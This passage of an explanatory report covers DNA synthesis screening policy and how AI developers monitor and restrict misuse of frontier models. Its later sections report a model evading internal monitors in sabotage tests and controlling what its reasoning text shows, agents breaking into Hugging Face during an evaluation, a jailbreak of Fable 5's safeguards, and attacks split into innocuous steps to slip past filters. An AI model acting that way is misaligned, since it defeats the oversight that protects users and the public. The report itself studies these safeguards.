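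The comparison also puts similarity search at a disadvantage, because it used a deliberately basic overlap score without the refinements of BLAST and similar programs. The score's failure doesn't show that a commercial screening tool would flag everything.

### Screening without revealing the order

DNA customers often want to keep their sequences secret, because a new drug may depend on them. People who maintain lists of hazardous sequences also have reason to keep them secret, since a detailed list could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a screening system based in Switzerland, uses cryptography to compare an order with a hazard list without revealing either.

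The supplier's software turns each short stretch of the order into a number h. It raises h to a secret random power r, which disguises it, and sends the result to SecureDNA's servers. The servers raise that to their own secret power k and send it back. The supplier's software then removes r:

((hʳ)ᵏ)^(1/r) = hᵏ

The result is a code that depends on the sequence and the servers' key, k. The hazard database stores codes made with the same key, so a match means that the order contains a listed stretch. The servers never receive h, and the supplier never receives the list. This works because the calculation uses a number system in which it is impractical to work out the secret power from the result. Several servers each hold part of k, so none can create codes alone.

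According to IFP, exact matching of this kind produces few false positives, even for short stretches of DNA. But changing one letter produces a completely different code, so the database has to include likely variants in advance, and any variant that nobody predicted will not match.

### The new US policy

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It will require anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another institution, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least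 eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The US government first published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. A 2024 framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, and the new policy came out 15 months after his deadline.

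| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | Mainly the supplier's own statement | Screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and tests of suppliers |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on who may sell them | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not approved |
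| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

The most important change may be the new evidence about how well suppliers screen orders. In 2025 Sentinel Bio's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome shipped to their co-working office, and the supplier asked no questions. A study published that year suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies support the general conclusion. Outsiders can't examine those studies, which is understandable because they identify specific weaknesses. Whether or not the studies hold up, a supplier's statement that it screens orders is poor evidence that it screens them well.

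NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and attack the screening systems to test them. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) recommended that outside assessors start by testing sequence software, because measurable standards for the other parts of screening still needed work. For example, two suppliers using identical software could still disagree about which customers are legitimate.

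An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to control where their staff buy DNA.

Reactions from biosecurity experts were mostly favourable, with reservations. 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress. But he pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. NTI also notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding.

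### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Because a benchtop synthesizer bypasses the supplier's screening, the new policy requires the machine to get approval from a verified screener before making a sequence. NTI says limited offline use is possible under conditions that NIST has verified.

Requiring an internet connection is difficult because some laboratories keep their equipment offline for security or confidentiality. IFP argues that modern cryptography makes screening possible even on disconnected machines. It wants manufacturers to build in the checks now, while few machines are in use, because changing thousands of them later would be much harder.

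The policy does not require changes to machines that laboratories already own. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers these machines a continuing risk. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back. The shortage of people working on the problem may be even more basic. In November, Monrad and colleagues knew of nobody who worked full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

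### Buyers without federal money

Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. This is a large gap, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to be using a federal grant. The policy can help stop such a person only if suppliers screen all their customers. Some probably will, since running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to start screening.

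Congress could close the gap within the United States. The Senate bill S. 3741 and the House bill H.R. 10197 both have bipartisan support, but neither had passed by 12 November, when NTI urged Congress to combine them. NTI wants the final law to cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. It also wants the Department of Commerce to issue binding rules within a year and NIST to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences.

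NTI's target is early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. There is reason for caution about this target because the Senate included screening requirements in a 2023 pandemic preparedness package, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, and supporters were still asking for a law in late 2026.

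The open letter of June 2026 shows how wide support for compulsory screening has become. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The Nobel Prize-winning protein designer David Baker also signed. The signatories also want compulsory records, which investigators could use to trace a dangerous order that escapes the first check, even when no single sequence would have looked suspicious.

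The letter proposes rules for DNA companies, not for the AI companies whose heads signed it, so the signers give up less by supporting it than they would by supporting a law on AI models. But major US synthesis companies have also endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market, even though they would bear the cost. Those that already screen have a commercial motive, because a law would impose the same expense on competitors that don't.

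### Rules in other countries

The UK, which already has screening guidance, made compulsory screening a priority in its 2025 biological security strategy. The European Union included screening in its Biotech Act, a package that otherwise mostly reduces regulation. New Zealand has also introduced screening legislation. In the United States, California has additional rules for some buyers at its two public university systems.

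A national rule can affect suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers needed screened DNA to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the US market could spread screening without an international agreement. This is most likely to work for suppliers that sell to US-funded laboratories, and much less likely for those that sell only in their own country.

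China has about a third of the world's roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, the United States a quarter and the EU 11%, so rules in just these places would cover most of those suppliers. A broader count makes the task look harder. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, cite a map of more than 700 known suppliers, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and the map probably includes many companies that make only short pieces of DNA, a less concentrated business.

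### Whether partial coverage is worth having

IFP argues that screening is useful even if some suppliers skip it, because an attacker looking for those suppliers often can't tell which ones screen, and risks an investigation by guessing wrong.

A simplified version of this argument shows what it depends on. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen and e the share of harmful orders that their screening catches. If an attacker picks a supplier at random, the chance that an order gets through is q = 1 − ce. Let d be the chance that getting caught ends the attempt, because the police intervene or the attacker gives up. If attackers otherwise keep trying, their chance of eventually getting the DNA is

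P = q / (q + (1 − q)d)

Suppose that screening catches 90% of harmful orders and that getting caught ends the attempt half the time. The attacker then succeeds 95% of the time if 10% of suppliers screen, 90% if 20% do, 71% if half do, and 44% if four-fifths do. Adding ten percentage points of coverage lowers the attacker's success rate about twice as much when coverage is high as when it is low. IFP's more detailed model also finds little benefit from patchy screening, and IFP's target is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030.

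If d is zero, P is 100% whenever coverage lets some orders through. Refusing an order then only delays an attacker who keeps trying, so much of the benefit comes from reporting. The argument also fails if the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen.

CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that, under the new US policy, the government will publish a list of approved suppliers, which federally funded buyers need in order to comply. But IFP had warned in June that public lists of suppliers that screen would make those that don't easier to find. A law requiring every supplier to screen would largely solve this problem within the United States, because unlisted companies could no longer legally sell without screening.

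### Cost and burden

Customer checks cost more than sequence checks. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, the human check would add roughly 7–20% and the AI-assisted one 0.6–1.7%. The checks would add less for regular customers, because the supplier doesn't have to repeat the full check for every order. A shared credential could reduce the cost further by letting researchers prove their identity once for several suppliers.

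Small suppliers may still worry that large ones will shape the rules to suit themselves, which is known as regulatory capture. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that uniform standards make capture less likely. The companies and scientists interviewed for it had already spoken in favour of legislation, so the interviews are poor evidence of what critics think. Free screening tools address part of the small suppliers' concern, but a small company still has to pay people to review matches and keep records for years.

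Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the US policy to give university biosafety officers much more work too, 王 reports. He still supports it because it will make DNA harder to misuse.

The most detailed estimate of whether screening is worthwhile comes from a UK analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which IFP summarises. It found that compulsory screening would produce £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, or a net £150 million a year over 20 years. This implies annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. The costs are relatively easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one, and there is no record of such attacks to estimate from. The benefits would still exceed the costs if they were only a third of the estimate, but not if they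 were a quarter.

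## Monitoring accounts and campaigns after answers are delivered

Deployment monitoring can't take back an answer the user already has, but the developer has more time for review. A slower, more capable model or a person can do the review and examine weeks of an account's activity at once.

Some misuse is visible only across an account or campaign. In September 2026 Anthropic documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses this operation to illustrate attacks whose separate requests may each appear harmless. Similarly, a developer can learn very little from one refused question about a virus, but forty versions of it in one evening suggest that someone is looking for a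 wording that works.

The developer can set a lower threshold for review than for blocking, as with the first stage of a cascade. This gives reviewers more to read and reduces the privacy of the people whose conversations they read.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI sets risk thresholds for accounts in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. An account that reaches one may get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a person then examines it. Reviewers can act against dual-use work if the account shows signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together or to get practical help with biology that OpenAI's rules forbid.

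OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for verified access, remove the user's access to the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists severity, repeat behaviour and legal requirements among the factors in enforcement.

The milder steps are important because the evidence is often ambiguous. If OpenAI mistakenly puts a security researcher under Astra's stricter refusal setting, the researcher loses most dual-use help but keeps the rest of the service, whereas a mistaken ban removes all access.

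Bans are especially awkward when the account belongs to a company that has built its own product on the model, because requests from thousands of people may reach OpenAI under that company's name. The company can attach a safety identifier to its traffic, which lets OpenAI trace behaviour to one end user and act against that person without cutting off everyone else. The identifier is optional, and its value depends on how well the company knows its users. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for dual-use fields and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

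A ban also applies only to one developer's service. The user can try another model, just as a customer refused by one DNA supplier can try another. Sharing the investigation's findings with other developers and the authorities is the only step in the process that addresses this.

### One real case among 500 flags

Suppose that a service handles one million exchanges, that its filter flags 0.05% of them, and that one exchange is truly harmful. The flag rate is the share of real traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system refused, and the other numbers are invented. If r is the probability that the filter catches the harmful exchange, the expected share of flags that are real is

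(1 × r) / (1,000,000 × 0.0005) = r / 500

Even a filter that never misses (r = 1) gives the reviewers 500 flags for one real case. At five minutes a flag, reading them all takes about 42 hours, roughly a working week for one person. A reviewer who has just dismissed several hundred false alarms may well dismiss the real case too.

Grouping flags by account makes a harmful user much easier to find. Suppose the million exchanges come from 20,000 accounts with 50 exchanges each. If false alarms fell at random, about 490 accounts would have at least one flag, about six would have two or more, and there would be only about a 5% chance that any account had three. Now suppose the harmful user needs repeated help, as OpenAI expects of a novice, and makes ten harmful requests instead of one, each with a 50% chance of being flagged. That account has a 95% chance of collecting at least three flags.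 A reviewer who opened only accounts with three or more flags would usually find just the harmful user's account.

In practice, false alarms cluster on people whose work resembles misuse rather than occurring at random. Suppose that 20 of the accounts belong to virologists and that the filter flags a tenth of their exchanges. About 18 of them would also reach three flags. The reviewer would then have 19 accounts to examine, which is still far better than 500 separate flags, but couldn't identify misuse among them by counting flags alone. The reviewer would also need context, such as where the user works and whether the requests fit together as a plausible research project.

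An attacker who spreads requests over several accounts weakens the method further. Ten requests from ten accounts would leave about five accounts with one flag each, hidden among about 490 others, so developers also have to look for coordinated accounts.

### What monitoring found in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was an espionage campaign that Anthropic links to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used AI at every stage, including to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but closing an account after a theft does not recover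 the stolen records.

In other cases, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, stole AI API keys during several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks at sign-up do little to stop someone using a stolen key, but a sudden change in the account's activity can reveal the theft.

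Those three weeks are how long the key stayed useful, not necessarily how long the misuse took to detect. The attacks themselves were much faster. Anthropic found that one breach went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A review that took a day would have been too late for both victims, but it could still have protected the next one.

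OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a different kind of case, in which the operators wanted to copy the model's hidden reasoning, not to build a weapon or break into other organisations' computers. Finding them also meant connecting many interactions. The earliest activity that the company had observed was in the first week of July, and the report appeared on 30 September 2026, so detection took less than about three months. The most useful figures for judging how well monitoring works would be the dates of the first harmful exchange, the first flag and the ban.

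Anthropic's report also includes five biology cases. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that researchers used Claude for advanced work with possible dual uses, and that Anthropic banned the associated accounts. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists got around the controls that keep out users in blocked regions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic withheld their names, their countries and the biological agents they studied, partly because it wasn't sure what they were trying to do.

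That uncertainty is hard to avoid with dual-use research, and Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Anthropic erred on the side of caution in every case. Hiding the purpose of the research is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but getting around a regional block is weaker evidence because a scientist in a blocked country has an innocent reason to do it. Some of the banned users may have had no interest in weapons.

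Only one of the cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos models. This fits Anthropic's view that the stronger filters on those models work. But Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months, and the cases are a selection from the misuse Anthropic detected, so they can't show how much it missed.

### Harm that the user did not ask for

AI agents can also do damage when the user has no bad intentions. For Astra, OpenAI runs a separate monitor for misalignment, which here means acting outside the user's instructions, such as by transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes that nobody requested. The monitor reads the agent's written-out reasoning, its actions and the conversation. It covers ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the Responses API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

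The monitor is asynchronous, so it runs alongside the agent without holding up each step for a check. This avoids delay, but the agent may have taken several more actions by the time the monitor raises an alarm. If the problem looks severe, the system can automatically pause or end the conversation. In some products, users can read an explanation, review the agent's actions and decide whether to resume with the monitor still running. API conversations can't resume once the system stops them. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

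OpenAI applies misalignment monitoring to all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost". But the system card describes several gaps:

- The monitor doesn't cover the Chat Completions API, another interface for developers. OpenAI's reason is that the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.
- Some requests through the Responses API carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor checks them and can send alerts, but it can't join them into a full record of what the agent did or pause the conversation.
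- The monitor may miss misaligned behaviour, and an agent may do harm before the monitor intervenes.

Monitoring that relies on a model's written-out reasoning has a further weakness, because the model may be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text. OpenAI tested how well its models follow instructions about what their reasoning should contain or look like. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when the company told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks without being detected.

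OpenAI had to instruct the model to hide in those tests, and in its other evaluations Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. The monitor is therefore more reliable at catching an agent that oversteps while trying to finish a task than one that deliberately hides something.

### Why review needs stored conversations

A developer can't compare today's request with last week's if it has already deleted last week's. But many business customers want zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no prompts or answers after it has processed a request. Banks, law firms and drug companies may have rules about who can see market-moving information, privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that a company has to notify its own customers and update its contracts when it lets another vendor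 hold its data.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default on its strongest models. It now keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to every version of Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2. Ordinary users saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

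Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that, by default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Under Anthropic's programme rules, human review of flags is the default for verified security users.

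Keeping exchanges for thirty days would cover the whole period in which the ShinyHunters affiliates used the stolen key, but not all of a three-month campaign, unless an early flag had preserved the oldest exchanges. Keeping them longer would help investigators but expose more private material if someone broke into the store.

### Monitoring without the developer reading the data

OpenAI promised in August to keep offering zero retention on its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The two companies' policies have since become more similar. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September and opened a public beta in late November. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported on 23 November that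 business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

Both companies' designs let automated systems look for patterns across stored conversations without giving the developer's staff access to the text.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's own cloud storage | With the customer, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls |
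| Who can read a flagged conversation | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| Latest known stage | In force since 9 June | Public beta since November | Tests with early customers in August |

In Anthropic's version, the monitoring system analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. When it finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team retrieves the case and investigates using its own records. Pogorelec reports that the beta works on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and that support for Microsoft's is still to come.

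Some eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention until they move to the new system. Anthropic's real-time filters still apply to them, but monitoring across sessions is weaker because, without stored traffic, the company has much less to review.

Handing flags to the customer works well if the culprit is a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen key, because the company wants to catch them. It works badly if the company itself is the attacker or its managers approve of what the account is doing. Anthropic's eligibility checks on organisations may reduce that risk but can't remove it.

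OpenAI's design deals with part of this problem by also sending OpenAI a signal with the category and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's staff don't see the content even when the system flags it. They may therefore have to restrict a customer without reading the evidence, and an honest customer may have to disclose confidential conversations to win an appeal.

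OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and to publish a technical white paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders need that paper to check whether the system finds patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversations. As a legal exception to zero retention, OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

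### What developers have to report to governments

Developers choose what to put in their threat reports, but the law requires them to report some incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

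The definition is narrow enough that a developer that bans a would-be attacker before anyone is harmed would usually have nothing to report under it. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers deaths or injuries from stolen model files or from loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

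The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The Act's definition of "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has already happened.

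These duties give governments little information about the attempts that monitoring stops. A developer that detects a group seeking help with a pathogen may have the warning that a DNA supplier or health agency needs, but neither law clearly requires the developer to share it if no harm has followed. Whether anyone outside the company learns about the group then depends mostly on the developer's choice.

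## Cyber misuse, where no order has to be placed

A model's answer can be the finished tool for a computer attack. Attack code is free to copy and can reach a machine on another continent within seconds, so nobody has days to review it, as a DNA supplier does with an order.

Finding a flaw and turning it into a reliable attack used to take skilled people a long time, which gave defenders some protection. AI models are removing that delay. Astra needed 41 hours in total for the browser attack described earlier. OpenAI also had it attack a well-protected operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the machine. Within 12 hours, Astra had a working attack that gave a user more control over the computer.

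### What can still stop an attack after the answer

A code-hosting site can scan the files its users publish and remove malicious ones. But security researchers also publish attack code, to prove that a flaw is real, and an attacker doesn't have to publish anything. A cloud company knows who pays for a server and how much traffic leaves it, and it can shut down a server that attacks other people, but it often learns of the attack from a victim. It usually doesn't read what its customers run, much of the traffic is encrypted, and an attack from a hacked account is recorded under the account owner's name.

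A DNA supplier can refuse to make a dangerous molecule, but code hosts and cloud companies can only refuse to store or run code that already exists, and the attacker can take that code elsewhere.

The target's own defences have better evidence of an attack than either. Security software can detect strange logins, programs that behave oddly and large amounts of data leaving the network. But by then the attack has begun, and a small clinic can't defend itself as well as a large bank. It is also unclear how well strong defences hold up against the newest models. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that the security company Irregular set on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one with all its protections in place. In OpenAI's kernel test, an attack did succeed against a hardened configuration. The two teams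 may define "hardened" differently, and OpenAI let the model run up to 64 helper agents, so more computing may explain part of the difference in results.

Patching is the closest equivalent to a supplier's refusal, because one repair can protect every user of a program. It works only once each owner has installed it, and the patch itself can reveal the flaw. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes use a patch or a public report to build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Imagine that half of the machines still at risk install the patch each week. The share still open after t days is then

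2^(−t/7)

An attacker who takes 30 days to write the exploit will find about 5% of the machines still vulnerable, while one who takes a day will find 91% vulnerable.

AI is pushing attackers towards the shorter time. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test that supplies 41 known flaws, with their patches, in the part of a browser that runs web code. OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still wrote working attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also used two flaws that nobody had reported.

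Defenders can use the same ability to repair software sooner. In December 2025 OpenAI was testing Aardvark, an agent that searches code for flaws and proposes patches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar product, Claude Security, which suggests patches for a person to review. The owner of a neglected server still has to install the patches for them to help.

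### Why one request is hard to judge

A request to find the flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from someone who wants to break in. The code rarely shows who is asking, and anyone can download open-source software. In biology, a reviewer can at least ask why a customer needs a particular pathogen. The same kind of question is less useful for software, because every organisation with a computer has a good reason to look for flaws in its own systems.

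The danger grows as the user asks the model to do more of the work. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much of an attack the answer would supply. A search for common flaws in private code supplies a small part. If the user also asks for an exploit for each flaw, the model does the main technical work. If the user then asks the model to find vulnerable systems and attack them, it does nearly everything.

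This also shows how an attack split into permissible steps gets through. A filter that blocks any request supplying more than a quarter of an attack will pass ten requests that supply a tenth each. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an AI-assisted espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a real case in which requests that each contributed little added up to a serious attack.

### Agents that run their own commands

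A filter has more evidence when an agent does the work, because it can check the commands, the addresses of the machines they reach and the results that come back. Two users may describe their projects in the same words, while one user's agent connects to a practice server and the other's connects to a hospital's server.

Actions can also be better evidence than the model's written-out reasoning. In a test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot, which is a decoy system. When the model had information that a monitor was reading its reasoning, that monitor caught fewer of the successful attacks. A second monitor that could also read the actions caught all of them. Breaking into a decoy is an obvious attack, so this second monitor would probably do worse on commands that a legitimate tester might also run.

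*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents examine the target themselves before deciding whether to help. The researchers tested eight models on 20 tasks, with vulnerable pages inserted into realistic copies of government, healthcare, power and transport websites. The agent examined the site and then refused, as they wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs. Six of the models refused at most 5% of the time. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are now several versions old, and newer ones may do better.

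Examining a system can show what it is, but not whether its owner has agreed to the test. Jones and colleagues suggest that agents should always refuse to attack systems in those four sectors, always help with obvious practice targets, and decide the rest from context. Always refusing would be simple to enforce, but it would deny help to a hospital that wants to test its own network. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program instead allows organisations that pass its strictest checks to do some work on critical systems.

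Much of the additional evidence arrives too late. A filter on a chat answer can still withhold the rest of the text, but a command takes effect on the other machine as soon as the agent runs it. To stop a harmful command, the filter has to check every command before it runs, and a long session may contain hundreds. OpenAI's misalignment monitor doesn't hold up the agent while it checks, so it may respond only after a harmful command has run.

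An agent can also attack without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards then in its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the filters that screen customers' requests are also useful during a developer's own tests.

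### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

According to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly every developer in the group treats the discovery of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, as a major warning sign. OpenAI gives a model its top cybersecurity rating, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help.
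- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

Astra is the first OpenAI model with this rating. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are rated one level lower, High, and use the safeguards OpenAI built for the GPT-5.6 models.

A rating describes what the model can do, but the developer still has to decide which requests to block. For users outside its trusted access programme, OpenAI restricts large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of exploit chains, which combine several flaws to get past layers of protection. Whether a request falls under these rules depends partly on the scale of the work and how its parts fit together, so a filter can't apply them just by recognising a forbidden topic.

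Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw is real) with standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for verified defenders. Defenders use such code to decide which flaws to repair first, so many of the blocked requests would have been legitimate. Fortune (2026) reported that the restrictions applied to nearly everyone at launch, because only a small group of testers, including the US government, had full access to Astra's cyber abilities.

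Anthropic divides cyber work into four categories. The table shows how it intended Fable 5's classifiers to treat each of them in July 2026.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to verified users |
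| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic's treatment of flaw-finding depends on what other models can do. This is a reasonable way to measure the harm Fable would add, but it is hard to apply because a classifier may have to judge how hard a flaw is to find before the model has found it. The boundary also moves whenever another developer releases a better model.

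The September policy replaced part of this rule by letting Fable look for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 is otherwise meant to block the same risky work as Fable 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable, yet the company reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. A wider margin can still produce fewer false positives if the updated classifier is better at telling the categories apart. The updated classifier still interrupts users more often than Opus 5's does.

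In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. This leaves more for the filters to catch, and a user's statement that a test is authorised is a poor reason to loosen them.

### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

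The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak because it unlocked routine defensive work that the filter blocks only as a precaution. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from universal ones and from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous ability.

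To support this view, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It doesn't show how far the technique could have gone, because the comparison covered only easy flaws and Fable might also have found hard ones. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, when it had a strong interest in getting its models back on sale.

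Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* expressed some sympathy for the restriction, arguing that if Fable is easy to jailbreak, it should face the same limits as Mythos. That follows if the jailbreak gives access to most of what Mythos can do, but one bypass that leads to routine work is a much weaker reason for imposing those limits.

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover unreported techniques. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they found both extraordinarily strong. The government allowed Mythos back for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day.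 Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the added limits as a response to the government's concerns.

The new classifier interrupted programmers more often by flagging more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right about the severity, programmers put up with those interruptions to close a gap that had exposed nothing especially dangerous. The suspension also cut off defenders who had been using Mythos to secure critical software.

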